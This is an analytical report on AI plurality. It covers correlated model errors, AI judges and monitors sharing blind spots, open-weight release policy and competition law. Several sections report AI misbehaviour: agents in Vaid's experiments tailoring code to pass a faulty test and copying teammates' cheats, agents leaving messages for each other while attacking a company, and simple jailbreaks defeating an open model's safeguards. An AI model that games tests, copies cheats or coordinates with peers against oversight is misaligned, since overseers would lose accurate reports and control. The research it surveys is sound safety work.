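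Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty employers that each use a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible method would reject, so shared mistakes explain only part of the difference.

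Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them even if their mistakes are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

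A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The paper's version of the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is. The paper sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

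Shared mistakes are a problem for plans to have one AI check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Meta Llama model's, although the Llama model got 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model got 41%.

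Some of the similarity may come from the questions. If half of an exam is easy and half is very hard, most students will get the same questions right without copying. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the data from Kim and colleagues with a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty. Most of the extra agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

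However, this method can hide real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model gets a question wrong, the method treats the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the similarity among them seemed to vanish, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models to the comparison. They could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method failed. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the similarity.

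If five AI monitors all miss a subtle act of sabotage, they have failed together, whether because they share a blind spot or because the sabotage is hard to detect. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since training one monitor differently could remove a shared blind spot but would not necessarily make a hard problem easier.

Forecasting gives another way to measure the loss of independence. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found an average correlation of 0.77. By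 the formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Spiro's figure probably overstates the problem. The study defined a forecast's error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both sensibly say 50% have identical errors whatever happens. Spiro gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

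### Are newer models more alike?

The evidence from 2026 mostly points to more agreement between models, though it is far from complete. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance. They compared the rankings with passages that readers had highlighted on the website of Glasp, where Nakayashiki and Watanabe work. In a typical document, each model or reader picked 14 of 70 sentences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival developers, shared 8.7 picks, while two readers shared 4.1.

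Much of this overlap came from the position and length of the sentences. After correcting for that, Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026, compared with 0.040 between two readers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 still agreed more than the readers did when the comparison treated models and readers more alike, but the gap halved. There is no correct answer to which sentences matter most, so this is evidence of shared judgment more than of shared error.

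Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found shared errors that an attacker could use. In almost 200,000 answers to programming questions, five models released by four developers between October 2025 and March 2026 sometimes told users to install software packages that do not exist. The models invented 2,282 package names, and all five invented 104 of them. An attacker who managed to register one of those 104 names for a malicious program could reach users of all five models. The shared names were less than 5% of the total, but models that made up names independently would hardly ever all choose the same one.

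Models can also agree more because they have improved. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that newer models from OpenAI and Google agreed more than their predecessors when measuring how specific a transcript's language was, largely because they counted more accurately. They still disagreed substantially, with a correlation of only 0.61.

The best-known claim about similarity between models concerns creative writing. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". Many answers compared time to a river. Different models' answers to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2.

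Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same request naturally resemble each other more than answers to different requests do. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain all of the similarity they found. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied, which suggests that part of the similarity comes from a default style that users can change.

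### How cheating spreads between agents

Systems that fail independently when working alone may have correlated failures once they can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

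When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared file showed them their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. On the next problem, agents saw no teammates' work, yet 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. This difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

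Catching the cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer running on the same model as the other agents rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. The model could recognize a violation when reviewing and still commit it when programming. This is somewhat encouraging for AI monitoring, since a monitor can apparently catch a fault it shares.

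Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds later, compared with 30% without warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the automatic check had accepted a cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule.

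These results are better evidence about copies of one model than about rival systems. About four-fifths of the agents, including all those in the networks, ran on a single OpenAI model, and five of the six commercial models were OpenAI's. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. If other models are as resistant, a mixed team might limit the spread of cheating, but Vaid's networks did not mix models. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model's developer is not a reliable guide to whether it will copy cheats.

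In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson writes that during OpenAI's security tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other while attacking another company, and some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies are likely to follow, and recommends using monitors from a different model family.

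### Shared mistakes and shared goals

Two models that make the same mistakes in chemistry can still pursue different goals, and models can also share a goal when their answers differ. The studies of test questions, forecasts and invented names measured only the models' answers. These studies are good evidence that several AI systems might miss the same danger or give the same bad advice, but weak evidence that the systems would join the same takeover.

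Similar training could give two models "the same goal" in either of two senses. Each might care only about its own score. They would then share a flaw and might both cheat in the same situation, a common-cause failure, but they would remain potential rivals because neither gains from the other's high score. Or both might want the universe full of staples, which would give them a reason to work together and remove the rivalry that plurality depends on.

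Vaid's experiments address this question more directly than the studies of test answers, because they measured whether models break a rule they have been given. Claude Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models differed greatly, which is mildly encouraging for a strategy that relies on having many different systems. But whether a model follows a rule about software tests is weak evidence of what a much more capable model would do with a chance to seize power. The shared part of the risk is clearly well above zero for ordinary mistakes, but its size is unknown for hidden goals.

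### What deliberate diversity would cost

The most thorough way to make AI systems different would be to train them on different data, with different methods and designs. That would mean paying for several large training runs. Some of the systems would also have to be built without the best known methods, which would probably make them less capable or less reliable.

Suppose five fully independent systems each fail with probability 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the five similar systems in the earlier example. The chance that all five fail drops from 0.10 to 0.002, but the chance that most of them fail rises from 0.11 to 0.16, and the chance that at least one fails rises from 0.50 to 0.83. Dung and Mai say researchers should often favor safety techniques that fail in different ways over more reliable ones that fail together. That is good advice if one working safeguard is enough, but it could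 be bad advice for AI systems if a majority must behave well or if a single failure is catastrophic.

Some diversity might be possible with a smaller loss of accuracy. Many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) tries to use this by training accurate predictors while limiting the errors they share. However, Goel and colleagues consider it an open problem to make a language model less similar to others without making it less capable. Their preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough.

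Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that Dung and Mai discuss, is a larger departure. It would be trained to explain observations and answer questions, and would have no goals of its own. It is meant more for safety than for diversity, but it might avoid flaws that arise when developers train AI systems to act on their own. Because it would not act on its own, it would be less useful to customers who want an AI to do the work for them.

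The cheapest way to diversify is to combine existing models. According to Anderson, developers usually monitor a model with a different one, but seldom with one from another family. Customers have little reason to diversify more. A hospital that chooses an unusual but slightly worse model bears all of the disadvantage, while much of the benefit goes to others, because the health system becomes less likely to fail all at once. Nagaraj and Lee's model likewise implies that connected institutions will spend too little on preventing shared failures. Deliberate diversity would therefore probably require a government or another large buyer to pay for it, or a rule that essential services keep a backup from a different developer.

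## Does releasing model weights keep AI capability spread out?

Releasing a model's weights puts a capable AI system under many people's control, but it doesn't give them the means to build the next one. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them from a few Chinese companies, were roughly three to seven months behind the best closed models on the market. Open weights can keep capability spread out only while those companies keep releasing them and the gap stays small.

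### What a release hands over

People who download the weights can run and modify the model without the developer's permission. Researchers can also look inside it for hidden goals. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who get a diagnosis by pointing a phone at a cassava leaf. The model is small enough to run on the phone, so it works without a signal.

Released weights can still come with legal limits on their use. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open under a license with "limited commercial terms" (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Such a license can restrict honest businesses but won't do much to stop a criminal who has the file.

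When everyone has the same weights, power depends largely on who has the most computers to run them. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each and just fit in the combined memory of two high-end Apple desktop computers. That setup might serve a small office, while a government or cloud company with hundreds of thousands of chips could run enough copies of the same model to do the work of a large staff.

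Developers also usually keep their training data to themselves. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the training or easily check what went into it.

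Released weights give other developers a starting point, since training an existing model further costs far less than training one from scratch. But developers who rely on this have to wait for someone else to publish the next base model. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, though followers can spend less. In rough estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that came out almost six months later and scored slightly lower.

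Having the weights also doesn't mean people can use them well. In a developer survey by Mozilla and SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who had given up on open models mostly gave problems with running them as the reason, not their cost.

### The case for open weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for releasing model weights in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and Zuckerberg didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's closed AI as it already depended on Apple's phones. On safety, he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can check bad actors because they have more computing power. He also doubted that secrecy would keep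 models from hostile states, which could steal them.

When model weights are open, governments and other large institutions may still be able to use their extra computing power to restrain a fraudster or a small gang, provided that defense isn't much harder than attack. But that computing power would also help a government overpower its citizens, so open weights do less to prevent a large institution from seizing power than to limit misuse by small groups.

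Meta has since changed course twice. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without having its weights. The October release of Muse Spark Open reversed this, with conditions, according to Chen (2026), *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta still kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson (2026), *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

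Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, expected AI assistants to become the main way people get information. He worried that if a few companies supplied all the assistants, those companies would shape public opinion everywhere. He argued that a free society needs many assistants for the same reason it needs many newspapers, and that open base models would let each country or community make its own. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he called concentration of power through proprietary AI the biggest danger from AI.

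LeCun's case doesn't require open models to match the frontier. It is strong for uses where the gap matters least, such as learning a neglected language or reflecting local values, which a six-month-old model can still do. But assistants built on the same base model would probably share many of its errors, so they might vary less than one would expect from so many assistants.

Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but denies that a handful of companies should therefore decide who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

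Konwinski argues that safety comes from error correction, as in medicine and aviation, where many people could study mistakes openly. He wants a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, frontier-scale computing and access to state-of-the-art models, but he does not support openness at all costs. He concedes that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories.

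The comparison with aviation works for mistakes that people can survive and study, but less well if a single mistake could kill millions. Outside researchers could also examine a dangerous model without everyone having a copy, and Konwinski's commons might allow this. The best part of his argument therefore supports wider access to frontier models, which is possible without publishing their weights.

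### Bostrom's long-run worry

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought the short-term effects of more openness would be mostly good. He was more worried about the long-term effects, because openness about code and science could make the race between developers closer around the time advanced AI arrives.

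If the leading developer is a year ahead, it can spend most of that year on safety tests and still finish first. If publication cuts its lead to a month, it has at most a month for tests. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives the same result when all capabilities are public. Openness about safety techniques doesn't have this drawback, and Bostrom thought it was probably good in both the short and the long run.

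He also saw that openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. So it may reduce the danger of a power grab while increasing the danger of an accident. Whether openness is better overall depends partly on whose interests count. People alive today gain more from fast progress, since some of them will die before new treatments arrive if progress is slow. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations has more reason to accept a delay that lowers the risk of catastrophe.

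The open-weight releases of 2026 are a mild case of what Bostrom feared. An open model that is several months behind doesn't help one leading developer catch another, and the leaders were already close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind. Open models do put competitive pressure on the leading developers, because one that paused for four months might find that its customers could download a model about as good as its best product.

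### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. He took an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and found when a public closed model had first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

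Epoch AI uses a different index, which combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, it has found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate was three months and about 7 points, so open models have not been catching up on this measure.

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a six-month lag equals about 7 points and a four-month lag a little under 5. The measured gap of 8 points is larger, partly because scores jump when new models come out. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 and Fable 5.2 scored 174, so if Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Fable 5.1 on this index, it is 8 points behind the leader after only three months. A lag in months can therefore make the capability gap look smaller than it is.

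The lag also depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models did worse when the test data were private. Developers can't train on private questions, even by accident, so results on private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle new problems.

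| Comparison | Lag of open models | Worth at 14 index points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days | 3.6 points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 4.7 points |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months | 7–8 points |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months | 5–7 points |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | 9–12 points |

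Amazon (2026) reported the same contrast when it released its open-weight model, Ergo. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company keeps out of training data, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus scored 85.3. Amazon chose the tasks and has a product to sell, but Ergo also finished 20 points behind Opus.

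All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading developers have not released. If a developer's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, an open model that trails the public one by three months is six months behind the internal one, or about 7 points.

There is some evidence that the gap between open and closed models may close. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, but that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Mozilla has long advocated open technology, and Epoch AI's averages don't show the gap closing.

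Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, expects them to stay in "a state of perpetual catch-up". In his newsletter, Interconnects, he argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make tasks much cheaper once they can do them. The newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A company that publishes its weights gets much less of that feedback because many users run the model elsewhere.

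A lag of a few months is probably small enough to stop one company from charging whatever it likes for ordinary AI services. The lag is less reassuring in a conflict, especially if the leader also has more computers. It would also matter more if progress sped up. At four times the present pace, a four-month lag would mean a gap of almost 19 points instead of almost 5.

### A few companies, mostly in one country

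In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Seven of the eight came from China, according to Mozilla. Raschka found that Ergo, the best American open model, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Some of the Chinese companies already withhold the weights of their best models. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Epoch AI's records show that Alibaba also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, although it released those of other Qwen models. Meta likewise releases some models and keeps a stronger one closed.

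A company that is behind can win users from the leaders by releasing its model weights for free, but if it took the lead, it would have more to gain from selling access. The companies most willing to release weights are therefore likely to be the ones that are behind, and they may stop if they catch up.

The Chinese government could also stop them. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) described meetings where Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed new export limits. On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reported that the targets include top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents.

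The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through APIs. If officials applied it to published weights, foreigners could still use the best Chinese AI through APIs but could no longer keep a copy. The developers, and through them Beijing, would regain control.

It isn't clear that China wants this. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech President Xi Jinping called for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply but is making clear that it can.

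The United States might reduce demand instead. Mozilla says Washington debated banning open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November officials were considering a rule that would make companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service.

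Neither government could delete the copies that people already have, which is an advantage of open weights over rented access. But after two years without a new open-weight release, users of those copies would be about 28 points further behind on Epoch AI's index, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 and GPT-5.5. Open weights thus give thousands of organizations control over their own copies, but a few companies, several of them subject to the same government, decide whether there will be a next model.

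### Releases that nobody can take back

A developer that sells access to a closed model can block an abusive customer, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies already in circulation, or see what people do with them. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can undo much of that training.

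Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open model from Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers have an interest in this result because they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3's cyber abilities above those of other open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use these abilities too. Whether defenders gain as much as attackers is important because the UK's cyber security agency has linked a rise in AI-assisted attacks partly to cheap open models.

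The unilateralist's curse is also worse for open weights than for closed releases, because one developer's mistaken decision to publish is permanent.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer might instead keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering removed 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth.

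This modest effect is not very surprising, because developers want their models to be good at programming, and breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. A model that can fix a flaw in a program can often work out how to exploit it.

Filtering may work better in biology, where dangerous work depends more on specialized facts that are rare in ordinary text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data, then training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had much less knowledge of the subject, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). Filtering was more than ten times as resistant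 as the safeguards that developers add after training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limitation now that people use AI models as agents that look things up. The models were also far smaller than Kimi or Muse Spark Open, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge.

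The evidence from Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, is less encouraging. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further. Filtering is probably still worth doing for biology, where it seems to hinder misuse more than it does for hacking. But it protects people only if every developer of a sufficiently capable open model does it.

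### Releasing in stages or after a delay

One compromise is to widen access in steps. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, with the largest last, so that it could watch for misuse before going further. In 2026 Anthropic instead kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private and gave access first to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

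GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Mythos Preview, so the defenders' head start was short. Staged release gives defenders only as much time as the next developer needs to catch up, and finding a vulnerability helps only if someone fixes it. Staged release also lets one company decide who counts as a trusted defender, which is the kind of private authority Konwinski objects to.

Delayed opening would eventually give everyone the weights. Under a six-month rule, Anthropic could have published Claude Fable 5 in December 2026. By Raschka's figures, that model was at least as good overall as Ergo but weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download. Publishing it would have done little to raise the general level of open models. But it would have given people a strong alternative to the Chinese models, so a decision in Beijing would matter less.

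In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools such as web search. A six-month-old model might add little danger in general but much more in cybersecurity, where open models trail by six to seven months. A single waiting period is therefore too crude, and developers could instead set one for each dangerous ability, based on what a model can do after testers try to remove its safeguards.

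As a test before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as its researchers could make it in biology and hacking. It still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous in either field. This test is better evidence than a test of the model's refusals, because it measures what a determined user could do with the weights.

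When many developers judge releases by marginal risk, each release may look acceptable because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total danger keeps growing. Delaying a release lowers that total only if defenders use the time, for instance to fix vulnerable software or improve the screening of DNA orders.

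## Can competition law and public policy stop one developer from dominating?

Competition law can stop a developer from buying its rivals or cutting them off from chips and customers, but it does little about a developer that pulls ahead by building better AI. Governments can also support weaker rivals directly, force leaders to share what they know, or put stricter rules on the largest developers. Most of these measures take years to work, and some conflict with proposals for rival developers to slow down together.

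### Why there may be few frontier developers

Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars however many people use it, while serving one more user costs very little. If a developer spends $5 billion a year on training and earns $100 a year from each customer after the cost of serving them, it needs 50 million customers to break even, so a market of 200 million can support at most four such developers. If training costs quadruple while the market doubles, each developer needs 200 million customers, and the market can support only two.

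Price competition reduces m and makes the problem worse. When customers think two models are equally good, the developers undercut each other until prices barely cover the cost of serving customers and neither recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large language models, found roughly this kind of competition among the leading developers. Customers benefit for now, but developers without rich backers may not survive.

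Chips and skilled researchers are also scarce, and Nvidia has a near-monopoly on the chips. In *AI monopolies*, published in Economic Policy, Korinek and Vipra expect AI developers to have growing reasons to combine with chip and data suppliers and with companies that put AI into consumer products. A company that owned every stage could favor its own model over its rivals' at each one.

User data could widen a developer's lead. Suppose one developer's market share is 10 points larger than its rival's, and the extra data it collects multiplies that lead by k each year. After five years, the lead shrinks to about 3 points if k = 0.8 and grows to about 25 if k = 1.2. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a threshold similar to k = 1 in a more detailed model, where strong enough feedback from data tips a market with several competitors into a monopoly.

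It isn't clear which side of the threshold AI falls on, but the record so far is mildly reassuring. Korinek and Vipra noted that one newcomer reached the top tier within 17 months. Anthropic was founded about five years after OpenAI and has had far fewer users for most of its existence, yet by October 2026 the two companies were level on Epoch AI's index.

Korinek counted at least 14 companies with frontier models in October 2024, according to INET's *Neural Network Effects*. The number in December 2026 depends on how "frontier" is defined. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the most capable public models. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 treats SpaceXAI as a fourth chief rival. Including developers up to about six months behind adds at least Moonshot and Amazon. These counts use different standards, so they don't prove that the number has fallen since 2024.

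Customers are more concentrated than this might suggest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied an estimated 88% of the models that businesses use through APIs. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Three companies that share 88% equally score about 2,580, and any less equal split scores higher. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

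A high score doesn't prove that the leading companies can exploit anyone, because they may have won their customers by being better. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, relies on work by the economist Carl Shapiro in which he makes this point.

### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

Competition authorities can block a merger that would seriously weaken competition. That power could stop Google from buying Anthropic, but it can't stop a developer from growing on its own. American, British and European law all let a company win a market by offering a better product.

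Merger review focuses mainly on competition, but keeping AI systems in balance depends on whether rivals are close enough in capability to resist the leader. Two developers that are each a year behind the leader might have enough chips to keep up if they merged. Blocking that merger would keep the number of developers the same but might leave the leader with weaker rivals.

Large technology companies have often invested in AI developers instead of buying them. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that such deals gave the investors some influence over the developers and required the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. The report described the risks to competition but did not undo any of the deals.

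In March 2025, after more than a year of deliberation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control. The CMA can, however, review deals that aren't structured as mergers. In 2024 it treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the team at Inflection, another AI developer, as a merger, and then cleared it.

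### Exclusive deals for chips, cloud computing and customers

Courts can forbid exclusive contracts, which can deprive rivals of something they need. US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolized internet search, and in September 2025 he barred the company from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini AI app. Phone makers that promote Gemini can therefore still promote a rival's assistant.

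European authorities have examined cloud computing more closely. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended that the authority investigate Amazon and Microsoft under a newer law that lets it set rules for individual companies. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether the two companies' cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes extra duties on the largest digital platforms. Such rules could make it easier for an AI developer to leave a cloud company that also backs one of its competitors.

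None of these measures increases the supply of chips. If one developer buys 40% of next year's supply through ordinary contracts, its rivals may still go short, even though there is no exclusive deal to challenge. A cap on purchases or a rule for sharing out scarce chips would address this directly, but competition authorities seldom impose either. Google also designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centers, so it doesn't need an exclusive supply contract that a court could forbid.

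### Letting rival products connect

Interoperability means different companies' products work together. If customers can take their chat histories with them, or use any AI assistant inside the apps they already have, a rival with a better model can win them over quickly. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta because its new terms kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp while Meta's own assistant stayed. Mehta's order went further in one respect by also requiring Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

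These measures weaken the data feedback that might tip the market. They do little to help a rival whose model is much worse, since customers won't switch to it even if switching is easy. Some EU officials want to extend the DMA to AI, according to ACT's *Antitrust at a Crossroads*. ACT, an industry group, opposes this, arguing that blunt rules discourage innovation and drive investment elsewhere.

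### Public computers for newcomers

Governments can lower the cost of entry by lending computers to developers that can't afford their own. The UK opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 AI chips, in July 2025. A model that takes three months to train on 100,000 similar chips would take about four and a half years on Isambard-AI, and would be out of date by the time it was finished. A machine of that size is useful for university research and for checking other people's models, but not for training a frontier model.

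The European Union has more ambitious plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These might support a serious competitor if one developer could use most of a site for months. Spreading the chips among hundreds of start-ups would be fairer but would probably produce no frontier model. Whoever allocates the chips also decides who gets to compete, so a government could gain the kind of concentrated control over AI that plurality is meant to prevent.

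### Making leaders share what they know

In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), Buterin, who proposed defensive acceleration, expects large organizations' advantages to compound. He wants governments to "mandate more diffusion", meaning the spread of knowledge, technology and control from leaders to followers. This approach is more direct than merger review and could affect a developer that grew without buying other companies.

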